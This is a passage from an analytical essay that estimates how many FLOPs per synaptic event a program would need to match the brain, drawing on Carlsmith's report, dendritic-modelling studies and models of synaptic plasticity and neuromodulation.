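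The formula contains three different sigmoids and eight other operations, so it takes 38 FLOPs if each sigmoid counts as ten. Its natural time scale is tenths of a second. For a neuron that receives 1,000 events per second, updating the formula ten times a second would add about 0.4 FLOPs per event, and even updating it every millisecond would add only 38.

### How far addition alone can go

Most experiments on dendrites activate a few synapses on an otherwise quiet neuron, usually in a slice of tissue. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) showed in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* that such tests can mislead. They simulated several versions of a pyramidal neuron from layer 2/3 of the cortex, with different ratios of NMDA to AMPA receptors. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses fired one after another, one version responded more strongly than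 the sum of its inputs, one about as strongly, and one less strongly. But when more than 800 synapses fired in the irregular patterns expected in a living brain, the strongly nonlinear version and the nearly linear one behaved almost identically.

The researchers then tried to predict the voltage at the cell body from the incoming spikes. A model that added up its inputs, each with a suitable time course, explained about 90% of the variance, whether or not it then applied a single nonlinearity to the total. A model with 23 sub-units in six layers reached 91.5%. Across a wider range of input patterns, the additive models explained at least 80%, and at least 90% in the patterns that best matched recordings from real dendrites. Extra layers never added more than about two percentage points.

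The results were similar in two other simulated cells. For a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, one sub-unit explained over 90% of the variance and five explained over 95%. For a granule cell from the cerebellum, which has short dendrites, addition alone explained 95%. The granule cell result matters for the whole-brain total because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells.

The channels in dendrites do still matter. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them from the simulation, each excitatory input had a smaller and briefer effect. But the channels mostly changed the size and duration of each input's contribution, and a program can include that without extra computation by storing a different weight and time constant. Chris Eliasmith similarly suggested to Carlsmith that some active channels may make dendrites *more* linear by boosting signals that would otherwise fade on the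 way to the cell body.

The largest improvement came from sending every input through two parallel channels, one fast and one slow, with time constants of about 6 and 26 milliseconds. The channels roughly matched the AMPA and NMDA currents. Using two channels helped more than increasing the number of sub-units from one to 23.

The 23 sub-units would need fairly little computation in any case. Each needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond, ten for the nonlinearity and one to add the result, so together they need about 250. The simulated synapses received a total of roughly 7,000 to 18,000 spikes per second, which works out to 14 to 36 FLOPs per incoming spike. If 800 synapses each received one spike per second, the same sub-units would need over 300 FLOPs per incoming spike.

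A weakness of this evidence is that the researchers switched off the neuron's spikes to study the underlying voltage. A one-millivolt error hardly affects the variance explained, but near the threshold it can determine whether the neuron fires.

Carlsmith also cites a 2019 paper by Songting Li and colleagues, who added one current to the point neuron to represent the interactions between inputs across the dendrites. Their model reproduced the voltage at the cell body of a neuron with complex dendrites. How much computation this saves depends on how finely the inputs are divided when calculating the extra current. A thousand synapses form 499,500 pairs, each requiring its own product, but sorting the synapses into a few groups leaves only a few products to calculate.

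### The branching-tree argument

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a general reason why dendrites can't add much computation. If dendritic computation consists of nonlinear functions applied to sums of inputs, and the dendrites form a branching tree, there can't be more functions than inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP for an addition and ten for a nonlinearity. A point neuron takes 1,000 additions and one nonlinearity, or 1,010 FLOPs. With ten sub-units of 100 inputs each, the dendrites take 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs, and the cell body takes another ten additions and one nonlinearity, making 1,120 in total. Each sub-unit adds 11 FLOPs. Even if every input had its own sub-unit, the extra 11,000 FLOPs would be only about 11 times the point neuron's total.

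This assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs each time it updates the neuron, as in time-step counting. Event counting requires far fewer additions, but the nonlinearities may still need updating every millisecond, because the currents in each branch keep changing after a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the neuron receives an average of one per millisecond, so the operations counted per spike would be one addition plus an update of every sub-unit.

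| Sub-units | FLOPs per update, adding all 1,000 inputs | FLOPs per event, adding only spikes that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (point neuron) | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 |

Carlsmith points out this problem himself. With 100 sub-units, accounting for dendrites doubles the compute estimate under the first method and multiplies it by 100 under the second.

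The right-hand column is probably too high for most purposes. Ten FLOPs is a generous allowance for a nonlinearity. The most common one in artificial networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero, takes one at most, and using it would reduce the figure for 100 sub-units to about 200. The program could also skip branches that have received no recent input, or update the slow NMDA currents every ten milliseconds instead of every one. A neuron may also need fewer than 100 sub-units. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, recalled Mel estimating that about five would be enough.

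A more basic weakness of the argument is that dendrites aren't strictly one-way trees. Voltage spreads in both directions, and spikes travel back from the cell body into the dendrites. A branch that responds to the order of its inputs also has to keep more than one running total. Several of Carlsmith's experts found the argument plausible, but Shaul Druckmann did not think modelling dendrites as small networks settled how much computation they need.

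### A seven-layer network for one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that dendrites do a lot of computation. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex in detail, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They gave it random input spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both at each millisecond from the inputs alone.

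As a check, they first tried an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to fit the layer 5 neuron. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units, in which each unit receives input from a short stretch of preceding time. This network explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.991, the probability that it rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one.

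Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the NMDA current, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well. That network gave almost no weight to synapses in the tuft, so a program imitating the altered neuron could ignore spikes there. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that imitating the full neuron takes five to eight layers.

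Carlsmith worked out how many FLOPs the seven-layer network uses, and Beniaguev told him that the estimate looked about right. It has 1,278 inputs, and each unit looks back over about 35 milliseconds. For each millisecond of simulated time:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-accumulates

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-accumulates

Rounding the total up to 10 million and counting two FLOPs for each gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If each input receives one spike per second, that is about 16 million FLOPs per synaptic event. Carlsmith multiplies by 10¹¹ neurons to get 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

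Some of this computation is easy to avoid because the first layer's inputs are ones and zeros, and nearly all are zeros. Each spike requires 35 × 128 = 4,480 additions, so at one spike per second per input, the first layer needs fewer than 6,000 additions per millisecond instead of 5.7 million multiply-accumulates. The other six layers still take about 7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 5.4 million FLOPs per event.

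The number of events is also artificially low. The 1,278 inputs are one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each short stretch of dendrite. The researchers made each synapse's firing rate proportional to the length of its stretch, so that it stood in for all the synapses there. A real neuron with 10,000 synapses would receive 10,000 events per second at the same average rate, and the same six layers would then take about 700,000 FLOPs per event.

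That is still a very large number, but Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound. Training may have missed a smaller network that works, and they tried only two kinds of network. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

### Smaller networks for the same neuron

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model that passed the same accuracy threshold on the same data as the seven-layer network, with 53,000 trainable parameters instead of about 10 million. It has about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network combines the incoming currents with the existing memories and updates the memories.

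The researchers then assumed that inputs on the same stretch of dendrite add up before anything nonlinear happens. This reduced the parameters to 8,104, and a version with 45 branches and 15 memory units needed only 5,329. That version scored 0.9915 for spikes, and its typical voltage error was 0.66 millivolts, compared with 0.71 for the seven-layer network.

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiply-accumulate per millisecond, which gives an approximate cost.

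| Imitator of the layer 5 neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s | FLOPs per event, for 1,278 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 16 million |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 83,000 |
| With branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 13,000 |
| With branches, smallest | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 8,300 |

The smallest model can run with even less computation. More than half its parameters are synaptic weights, and all its synaptic currents decay at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total per branch and use a weight only when a spike arrives. This reduces the computation to about 4.8 million FLOP/s, or 3,800 FLOPs per event. At 10,000 events per second, it is about 500 FLOPs per event.

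By Lennie's count, the cortex has 19 billion neurons. If every one needed this model, they would take about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or around 900 FLOPs for each of 10¹⁴ events per second. That is probably too high, because layer 5 pyramidal neurons are among the largest and most elaborate cells in the cortex. In 2020, Carlsmith regarded the seven-layer network as one of the few pieces of positive evidence that the brain might need far more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The 2023 model of the same neuron puts the estimate for the whole cortex below that figure.

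The result still doesn't support the one-addition model. Spieler and colleagues also trained a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron on the data. It had a voltage error of 2.29 millivolts and scored only 0.91 for spikes, which means it misranked a random pair of milliseconds about ten times as often as the smallest branched model. The leaky memory model also did much worse without its hidden layer or with fewer than about ten memory units. The branched model worked well only when it grouped inputs that were neighbours on the real dendrite. Inputs within a branch seem to combine by something close to plain addition, while the branches combine in a strongly nonlinear way.

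This result differs from the 90% that Ujfalussy and colleagues got from addition partly because the cells were different. The simplest leaky memory model, which has one memory unit and adds up its inputs, had a voltage error of 1.60 millivolts for the layer 5 neuron. Judging by how error and variance correspond for the seven-layer network, it explained a little over 70% of the variance. Ujfalussy and colleagues also gave their additive model several time constants and didn't require it to predict spikes to the millisecond.

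Nobody knows whether a brain needs such exact spike times. Beniaguev and colleagues considered 0.991 a good fit, but no task requires that threshold. If firing rates are enough, the two-layer models may be adequate at a few FLOPs per event, but if exact times matter, hundreds or thousands of FLOPs per event seem more realistic.

### What a neuron can be taught

Carlsmith disagrees with some readers who took the seven-layer result to mean that one neuron has the computing power of a deep network. He argues that a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer, which is similar to the point Max H made with his example of a gas.

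Beniaguev and colleagues give a reason for caution. In their account, learning changes only the synaptic weights, which correspond to the first layer of the network, while the later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. An engineer, by contrast, can train all seven layers of the network to do something new.

As a direct test, they proposed teaching a layer 5 neuron something that such a network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do this. Moldwin and Segev (2020) tried a simpler version in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*. They took a detailed simulation of a layer 5 neuron, including its nonlinear dendritic channels, and adjusted only its synaptic weights to sort 100, 1,000 or 2,000 input patterns into two classes. It did about as well as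 a perceptron, an artificial unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The simulated dendrites therefore gave the neuron no obvious advantage over the one-addition model on this task.

The training method was designed for a perceptron, though, so it may not have found tasks or weights that exploit the dendrites. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes dendritic spikes in human neurons that are strongest for moderate input and weaker for strong input. A branch with such spikes can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or. No single perceptron can do this, but a program needs only an extra comparison or two.

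The same review reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. Researchers trained networks with 128 units per layer on simulated layer 2/3 neurons from both species, and networks of every depth tested predicted the human neuron's spikes less accurately. The human cell has more dendrite, and its NMDA current rises more steeply with voltage. The cell can support about 25 independent NMDA spikes, compared with about 14 in the rat cell. An estimate based on rat neurons may therefore be too low for a human brain. The comparison doesn't measure how many more FLOPs a human neuron needs, because a poor fit shows only that imitating the cell takes a bigger or better-designed network. If the FLOPs needed rose in proportion to the number of independent NMDA spikes, the human neuron would need less than twice as many as the rat neuron.

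### Dendrites in living animals

All these networks imitate simulated neurons, which may not behave like real ones. Ideally, researchers would fit a model to recordings of every spike that reaches a living neuron and of the neuron's output. Ujfalussy and colleagues noted in 2018 that no such data existed. Instead, they adjusted the inputs to their simulated neuron until the voltage in its dendrites resembled recordings from the visual cortex of living mice.

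In those recordings, a dendrite's voltage jumped to a plateau when the mouse saw stripes at certain angles, and the plateaus made the neuron more selective for its preferred angle. This is good evidence that dendritic nonlinearities occur during normal vision and affect what the neuron signals. A model with the right additive weights might still reproduce most of that selectivity, as one did for the simulated cell.

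Jason Moore and colleagues reported recordings from rat dendrites in 2017. According to Carlsmith, the dendrites spiked about five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. Carlsmith reasons that a process using so much energy would be unlikely to have evolved if it were useless.

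High dendritic spike rates don't necessarily require many FLOPs. If a neuron fires once a second, and in that time receives 1,000 synaptic events and produces ten dendritic spikes, a program could use 100 FLOPs per dendritic spike and add only one FLOP per synaptic event. The harder task is calculating when the dendritic spikes occur, which is what the sub-units are for. If dendritic spikes use most of the energy, they would leave less for ordinary spikes in Lennie's energy budget. The brain would then have fewer synaptic events, and each would have to account for a larger share of the dendrites' computation.

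### Networks built from more complex neurons

A brain could also use complicated neurons to do the work of a larger number of simple ones. Researchers can test this in artificial networks. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, built a network whose units received sensory input and feedback in separate compartments. The separation helped layers coordinate their learning, and the network classified images better than a single-layer network did.

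Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*. They connected leaky memory neurons into networks and varied the number of neurons, the complexity of each and the number of connections. The tasks included adding two spoken digits, with the sound encoded as spikes, and predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia. Networks did better with more neurons and with more complex ones, but when the researchers fixed the total number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity worked best. For one number of parameters, the best layer had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and for four times as many parameters, it had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity was also best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

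The best number of memory units is close to the 15 or 20 needed to imitate a layer 5 neuron. This may be a coincidence, since the best number changes with the budget, and the units in these networks differ somewhat from those fitted to the cell. But the match makes it more plausible that complex dendrites are worth having and aren't just a by-product of how cells are built. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network with a fixed number of synapses per neuron, and varies which parts of the sensory input each neuron receives. The benefit of a well-chosen arrangement varied with the complexity of the neurons, so the value of a synapse in these networks depends on the dendrite it connects to.

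A program that only has to match the brain's performance can use more neurons and make each one simpler, and near the optimum it loses little by doing so. Imitating a layer 5 neuron to the millisecond takes thousands of FLOPs per event, but a network that does the same job with different neurons may not need that many.

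## Plasticity and neuromodulation: the cost of changing the synapse

All the counts so far are for fixed synaptic weights. In a brain, a synaptic event can also change the synapse's weight. *Synaptic plasticity* is any change in a synapse's strength caused by activity, and the change can last from milliseconds to years.

Engineers usually train an artificial network by adjusting its weights, then freeze the weights to run it. *More than MACs* points out that brains don't have these separate phases, because people can use new information as soon as they get it. A synaptic event may therefore contribute to both training and running. Tying your shoes takes little learning once you know how, but the brain can also learn unfamiliar tasks, so Carlsmith includes learning in his estimate of the computation needed to match a brain. He considers it one of the most uncertain parts of the estimate.

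### Synapses that tire and recover

The fastest changes, called short-term plasticity, last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. They come from the used-up vesicles and leftover calcium that make one release affect the next. A standard model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram describes the loss of transmitter with one variable, r, the fraction of the supply that is ready for release. Each spike uses a fraction u of whatever is ready, so its effect on the receiving neuron is w × u × r, where w is the synaptic weight. After a time Δt without spikes, r has recovered to

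1 − (1 − r) e^(−Δt/τ)

Suppose u is 0.5 and the recovery time τ is 500 milliseconds. A second spike that arrives 50 milliseconds after the first has only 55% of the first spike's effect. If it arrives one second after the first, it has 93%.

A program can do all of this when a spike arrives, because r recovers along a known curve. If an exponential counts as ten operations, each event takes 18 FLOPs, including the addition to the receiving neuron. Modelling the calcium takes a second variable and another 16 FLOPs. Looking up the exponentials in a table instead of calculating them reduces the total from 34 FLOPs to 14.

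It can fall much further if synapses share parameters. The variables depend only on the spikes coming down the axon, and all the synapses of one axon receive the same spikes. If those synapses also weaken and recover at the same rates, the program can calculate the variables once per spike for the whole axon. Each event then takes one multiplication and one addition. Release probabilities vary a lot between synapses, so a realistic program would probably need several groups of synapses per axon, but it wouldn't need thousands.

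In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, Zador calls it a historical fluke that artificial networks ignore synapses of this kind. Short-term plasticity is also his favourite explanation for how the brain holds information longer than a spike or a synaptic current lasts. If he is right, a program that leaves it out would lose something important, but including it would add only between a few and a few dozen FLOPs per event.

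### Counting a spike-timing rule

Longer-lasting plasticity often depends on the activity of both the sending and receiving neurons. Rules that change a synapse this way are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In one well-studied kind, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, when it may have helped cause the firing. It gets weaker if the spike arrives just after.

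A program can keep track of the timing with two traces. One trace, x, jumps by 1 whenever the sending neuron fires, and the other, y, jumps by 1 whenever the receiving neuron fires. Both decay between spikes:

dx/dt = −x/τ

dy/dt = −y/τ

The weight changes at two moments:

when a spike arrives: w → w − A₋y

when the receiving neuron fires: w → w + A₊x

The constants A₋ and A₊ set how fast the synapse's weight changes. If both are 0.01 and τ is 20 milliseconds, a spike that arrives 10 milliseconds before the neuron fires raises the weight by 0.0061, and one that arrives 10 milliseconds after lowers it by the same amount. At a gap of 100 milliseconds, the change is less than 0.0001.

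Each of these changes takes one multiplication and one addition or subtraction. If the two neurons fire equally often, there is one change of each kind per event, which takes four FLOPs. Keeping the weight between zero and its maximum takes one comparison per change, bringing the total to six. The traces are stored per neuron, not per synapse, so each neuron needs only two. Decaying both every millisecond takes 2,000 FLOP/s, or two FLOPs per event for a neuron that receives 1,000 events per second. The whole rule therefore adds about eight FLOPs per event.

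The figure is higher for neurons that fire more often than their inputs, because every incoming synapse needs an update each time the receiving neuron fires. If the neuron fires at ten times the input rate, the weight changes take 33 FLOPs per event instead of six.

An inefficient program could use far more FLOPs to implement the same rule and produce the same weights. If it stored a separate trace at every synapse and updated it every millisecond, the decay alone would take 1,000 FLOPs per event at one spike per second.

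It is unclear whether brains follow a rule this simple. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, Jonas, a computer scientist, notes that researchers can reliably produce spike-timing plasticity outside a living animal, but have much less access to what happens in an animal behaving normally. He thinks the complexity of learning is even harder to estimate than the complexity of firing.

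### Rules that wait for a reward

An animal often learns whether an action worked only seconds later, after traces that last 20 milliseconds have faded. Three-factor rules solve this by making the synaptic change depend on a third signal. In an example Marblestone gave Open Philanthropy, a synapse gets stronger if both neurons were active and dopamine, a chemical associated with reward, was present in roughly the last three seconds.

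The synapse needs some way to remember that the two neurons were active together. In these models it sets a flag, f, which fades over a few seconds and has no effect on transmission. The weight changes only while dopamine is present:

df/dt = −f/τ

dw/dt = D(t) × f

Here D(t) is the amount of dopamine. If τ is three seconds, a pulse of dopamine two seconds after the neurons fired together changes the weight about half as much as an immediate pulse.

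Updating both quantities every millisecond would take three FLOPs each time, or 3,000 per synapse per second. This looks hard to avoid, since dopamine can arrive at any time, including while the synapse is silent. But if all the synapses in a region receive the same dopamine and their flags fade at the same rate, the program can keep one running total for the region:

G(t) = ∫ D(s) e^(−s/τ) ds, from time 0 to t

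Between time t₁ and time t₂, a synapse whose flag hasn't been reset changes its weight by

F × (G(t₂) − G(t₁))

where F is the flag's size, scaled to allow for when the synapse set it. The program can therefore ignore the synapse until it next needs the weight or the flag, and then catch up with one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. Combined with the spike-timing rule, this comes to about 12 FLOPs per event for the weight changes, plus the traces.

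The shortcut fails if something local and unpredictable controls the flag. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* describes a rule in which whether a synapse changes depends on both reward and the calcium at that spot on the dendrite. The researchers used it to train a single simulated neuron to respond to certain combinations of features but not to the same features combined differently. The neuron got about 90% right with noise, and they then let the inhibitory synapses learn as well, to make the responses more distinct. A program that uses this rule has to compute the calcium level, which depends on the voltage in that part of the dendrite, so it needs the dendritic sub-units even if a point neuron would be enough to run the network.

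### Published budgets for learning

Carlsmith's figure of 3 to 5 FLOPs per update for Hebbian rules comes from Chris Eliasmith, whose large brain models often learn by a rule that combines the activity of both neurons with an error signal. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he explains that the rule requires a couple of multiplications and then a change to the weight, and that the total depends on how often the program applies it. Applying it once per event takes 3 to 5 FLOPs per event. Applying it every millisecond takes 3,000 to 5,000 FLOPs per event at one spike per second, and ten times that at one spike every ten seconds.

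Sarpeshkar allowed at least 10 FLOPs per event for learning, on top of his 40 for the current.

Other estimates express the computation needed for learning as a multiple of what the network needs to run without learning. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. Carlsmith estimates that a network that learns this way needs about twice the computation of a static one, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward pass. Engineers who train language models usually count the backward pass as two forward passes, since it calculates both the error to send back and the change to each weight, which would bring the total to three times that of a static network.

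These multiples don't convert neatly into FLOPs per event, because gradient descent normally uses graded activity and updates every weight at each step. Running the rate model at ten updates a second takes 20 FLOPs per event when each synapse receives one spike per second. Training it at every update would add another 20 to 40 FLOPs per event.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards, who studies how brains might learn by gradient descent, compares it with two alternatives. One is to make random changes and keep those that lead to reward, which takes less computation per step but becomes very slow in large networks. He doubts that this method would let people learn from as little data as they do. The other is to use more sophisticated methods that also measure how the slope of the error changes, but the computation they need per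 step grows much faster than the number of synapses. Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses them. Richards guesses that learning multiplies a budget of roughly one FLOP per event by about ten.

The most elaborate model on Carlsmith's list is by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi (2016). If synapses change easily, new memories overwrite old ones, and if they don't, the network can't learn. Benna and Fusi solve this by giving each synapse a chain of variables, of which only the first, the synapse's weight, affects transmission. Each variable pulls on its neighbours, like the water levels in a row of connected tanks, and those further along change more slowly. A brief experience moves only the first few variables, while a repeated one gradually reaches the slow ones. If something later disturbs the weight, the slow variables pull it back towards its old value.

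Updating a variable uₖ in the middle of the chain takes six FLOPs:

uₖ → uₖ + a(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + b(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

With ten variables, updating all of them at every event takes about 60 FLOPs, but the slow ones don't need updating that often. If each variable changes half as fast as the one before, and the program updates it half as often, the average stays below 12 FLOPs per event however long the chain is.

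Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that the model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one number per synapse. Both ends of the range come from experiments by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues. They gave each synapse of an artificial network 30 extra variables, which gives the high end, but their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, which gives the low end.

| Basis for the estimate | As published | FLOPs added per event, if running takes one |
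|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | 3 to 5 per update | 3 to 5, at one update per event |
| Sarpeshkar | at least 10 per event | at least 10 |
| Gradient descent | about 2 × a static network | about 1 |
| Benna and Fusi | about 2 to 30 × a static network | about 1 to 29 |
| Richards | about 10 × | about 10 |

The last column is based on running the network at one FLOP per event. If a faithful dendrite model takes 500, doubling that for learning adds another 500. Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, the same range as for transmission.

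Carlsmith also considers an argument from energy. Lennie estimates that signalling and keeping neurons ready for it use more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total computation. This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

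### Slow changes and fast bookkeeping

Some forms of learning happen so rarely that they add almost no computation per synaptic event. In adult mice, Yi Zuo and colleagues found that only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. In a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, replacing 5% every two weeks comes to about four million replacements per second. At 10¹⁴ events per second, that is one replacement for every 24 million events, so even a million FLOPs per replacement would add only 0.04 FLOPs per event. New neurons form even less often, and most estimates for the adult human brain are hundreds a day or fewer.

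Many changes in synaptic strength are also slow. Building new receptors takes time and materials, and even gene activation that biologists call rapid can take minutes. A memory that has to last for years can't depend on a weight that changes with every spike.

But a weight that rarely changes can still depend on variables that change constantly. Marblestone made this point to Open Philanthropy about the flags in three-factor rules. A synapse might have to compute at every spike whether to set its flag, even if the flag takes many seconds to have an effect and usually has none. Spike-timing plasticity also has to distinguish intervals of a few milliseconds, however long the resulting change lasts.

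The amount of computation therefore depends on whether a program can skip from one spike to the next. A program can do this for a flag that only fades, but perhaps not for several variables that affect one another in complicated ways.

Carlsmith mentions an estimate by the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla that chemical reactions inside a neuron perform about a million "computations" per second. That would be 1,000 computations per event for a neuron that receives 1,000 events per second, or 100 per event for one that receives 10,000. Nobody has shown that these computations are equivalent to FLOPs, or that the brain needs most of them to learn.

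### Several rules in one neuron

In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported that a single neuron uses more than one learning rule for its synapses, whereas most models use only one. According to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, they wanted to find the rules that select which synapses change when an animal learns. They watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice over the days the animals learned a movement, and recorded the activity of both the synapses and their neurons.

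Synapses on the basal dendrites, which grow from the base of the cell body, got stronger if they tended to be active when the neuron fired, much as a Hebbian rule predicts. Strengthening on the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, depended more on whether a synapse was active together with its neighbours. When the researchers suppressed the neurons' firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones strengthened as much as before.

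Wright told the news site PsyPost (*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*) that several rules together may give neurons much greater computational capacity than people usually assume. That may well be true, but it hardly changes the number of FLOPs. A program would use the spike-timing rule above for the basal synapses. For an apical synapse, it would replace the trace of the neuron's own firing with a trace of recent activity on the same stretch of dendrite. If an apical spike adds to the traces of ten neighbours, the event takes ten more additions.

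Simulations had already suggested that synapses can strengthen without the neuron firing. *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity* showed that a few neighbouring synapses can set off an NMDA spike that strengthens them. In the model this happened at the far ends of basal dendrites, so the division between basal and apical dendrites may be less neat in real neurons. Inhibitory synapses also differ by location. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked them in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. After the mice learned to fear a sound, the inhibitory synapses on dendrites reorganized, while those at the start of the axon became more stable.

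With a location-dependent rule, the program must store which synapses are neighbours, and location seems to matter for memory. Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, found that when mice form memories close together in time, changes on the same stretches of dendrite link those memories. A point-neuron model can't learn in this way because it has no dendrites.

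### The case for a thousand FLOPs or more

One expert interviewed for Carlsmith's report has since argued for about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. He gets this figure by imagining around ten variables in each small compartment of the cell, which interact in important nonlinear ways and change about 100 times a second. His estimate would be much lower for running a brain that doesn't learn. He points out that chemistry inside the cell can't be ignored in learning just because it is too slow to affect the response to a spike, which is the usual reason for ignoring it.

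Since the figure is a rate, the number of FLOPs per spike depends on how often spikes arrive. It is 1,000 at one spike per second and 10,000 at one spike every ten seconds. The whole-brain total is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 10¹⁵.

If the picture is right, 1,000 is probably too low. It allows one FLOP for each update of each variable, and variables that interact need more than that. If each of the ten depended on all the others, even a linear update would take 100 multiply-accumulates, or 20,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. On the other hand, synapses that share a compartment would also share the FLOPs needed to model it. The figure of ten variables is the weak point. A synapse contains plenty of chemistry, but Richards notes that its main purpose may be to maintain a single weight, which is difficult when the synapse's proteins constantly break down. Experiments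 showing that disturbing the molecules disrupts plasticity don't settle this, because the result would be the same either way.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an even higher estimate in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*. His high-end estimate treats each neuron as a three-layer network that trains itself internally, which he thinks could multiply a simple count by about 10⁵, to 10²⁰ multiplications per second. But his estimates span about ten orders of magnitude, and he thinks today's hardware may already be enough.

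Kording suspects that the brain adjusts ion channels as well as synapses. To improve a synapse, the brain has to work out how that synapse affects the neuron's firing, and it could use the same calculation to improve the neuron's ion channels. Neurons have far more ion channels than synapses, but neuroscientists have mostly ignored ion channel plasticity because it is hard to measure.

Some evidence supports his claim about the channels. Labno, Warrier and colleagues (2014), in *Local Plasticity of Dendritic Excitability Can Be Autonomous of Synaptic Plasticity*, made a small part of a rat neuron's dendrite less excitable without stimulating any synapses. When a spike travelling back from the cell body met a raised voltage in the dendrite, the cell chemically modified potassium channels, which caused a lasting drop in excitability. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*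 describes changes in the opposite direction, where part of the dendrite becomes more excitable when its synapses get stronger.

This needn't add much computation to learning. Channels of the same type in the same small patch of membrane act together, so a program needs only one number for the group. If a neuron has 1,000 compartments with 12 types of channel in each, the program has 12,000 numbers to adjust. A neuron with 10,000 synapses already has 10,000 weights, so the channels roughly double what the program has to learn. Running a neuron with 1,000 nonlinear compartments would add more computation than the extra learning, and Kording thinks that something like this is necessary.

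Jonas is more worried about memory. He has heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store, and he mentions research on whether neurons store some of it in DNA. He thinks such storage would change the estimates by several orders of magnitude. It would certainly change estimates of memory, but its effect on FLOPs depends on how often the neuron uses what it stores. A program that reads each stored number only once a day does almost no arithmetic with them, however many there are.

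I find nothing in these arguments that rules out 1,000 FLOPs per event, but they mostly show how little anyone knows about the inside of a synapse.

### Chemicals that many cells share

A *neuromodulator* is a chemical signal, such as dopamine, that alters the behaviour of many neurons or synapses, usually more slowly than ordinary transmission. Others are neuropeptides, a large family of small proteins that drift through the space between cells and can act on neurons hundreds of micrometres away. Almost all neuropeptides work through receptors that set off a chain of reactions inside the cell. Their effects begin after hundreds of milliseconds and can last for minutes.

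Zador argues that signals like these add little computation, because one message sent to all cells takes fewer bits to specify than a separate message to each. Take a region with a million synapses that each receive one spike per second. Updating a single dopamine level for the whole region ten times a second, at ten FLOPs per update, adds 0.0001 FLOPs per event. If dopamine also scales each synapse's response, the program needs one more multiplication per event.

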